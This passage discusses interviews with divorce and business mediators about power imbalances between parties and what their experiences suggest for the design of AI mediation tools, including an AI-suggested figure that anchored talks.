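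The mediators disagreed about whether to intervene when one side was doing badly. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought pushing people towards a particular agreement would overstep her role. Stephen had stepped in when a husband wanted to leave his wife with nowhere to live, and argued with him until the couple reached what Stephen considered a fair agreement. This worked because the husband could be persuaded. If it had failed, Stephen could only have ended the mediation, which might have left the wife worse off.

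Weaker parties sometimes want an unequal settlement. Ana, another divorce mediator, described clients who had suffered domestic violence and chose to give up things they could have won in court to get out of the marriage sooner. Each month of delay hurts such a client far more than it hurts her husband, and a mediator that approved only even splits would keep her married longer. But an unequal settlement would let the husband profit from harm he caused, because his violence is the reason delay hurts her so much. A formula that takes the harm from delay as given doesn't distinguish her case from that of a buyer who needs a bicycle by Monday.

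Mediators can miss the inequality altogether. Ivy, a mediator, thought a 30-minute session with a couple had gone quite well until the husband wrote that his wife was verbally abusive and that they couldn't continue together. Ivy told the researchers she wouldn't have noticed otherwise. An AI mediator that sees only written offers from two representatives would have even less information.

Some lawyers arrive at mediation ready to fight a court case, and some earn more if the dispute goes on. Noah, a business mediator, handles them by talking to the most reasonable executive in the room instead of confronting the lawyers. Forethought's mediator could do something similar, since its design lets it speak to the principals directly. This should work when a representative is tougher than its principal wants, but it will fail when the principal chose the representative for its toughness.

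Many of the mediators wanted help from AI, but one of them, Lina, had a case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the talks stalled. Garcia Ayala and colleagues saw a related problem with a tool they imagined but didn't build, a screen showing each side's position and the range in which a deal was possible. If a lawyer made an extreme demand, the screen would display it as a real limit, making the range look smaller. If the mediator removed the demand, the lawyer could reasonably say that the mediator had taken the other party's side.
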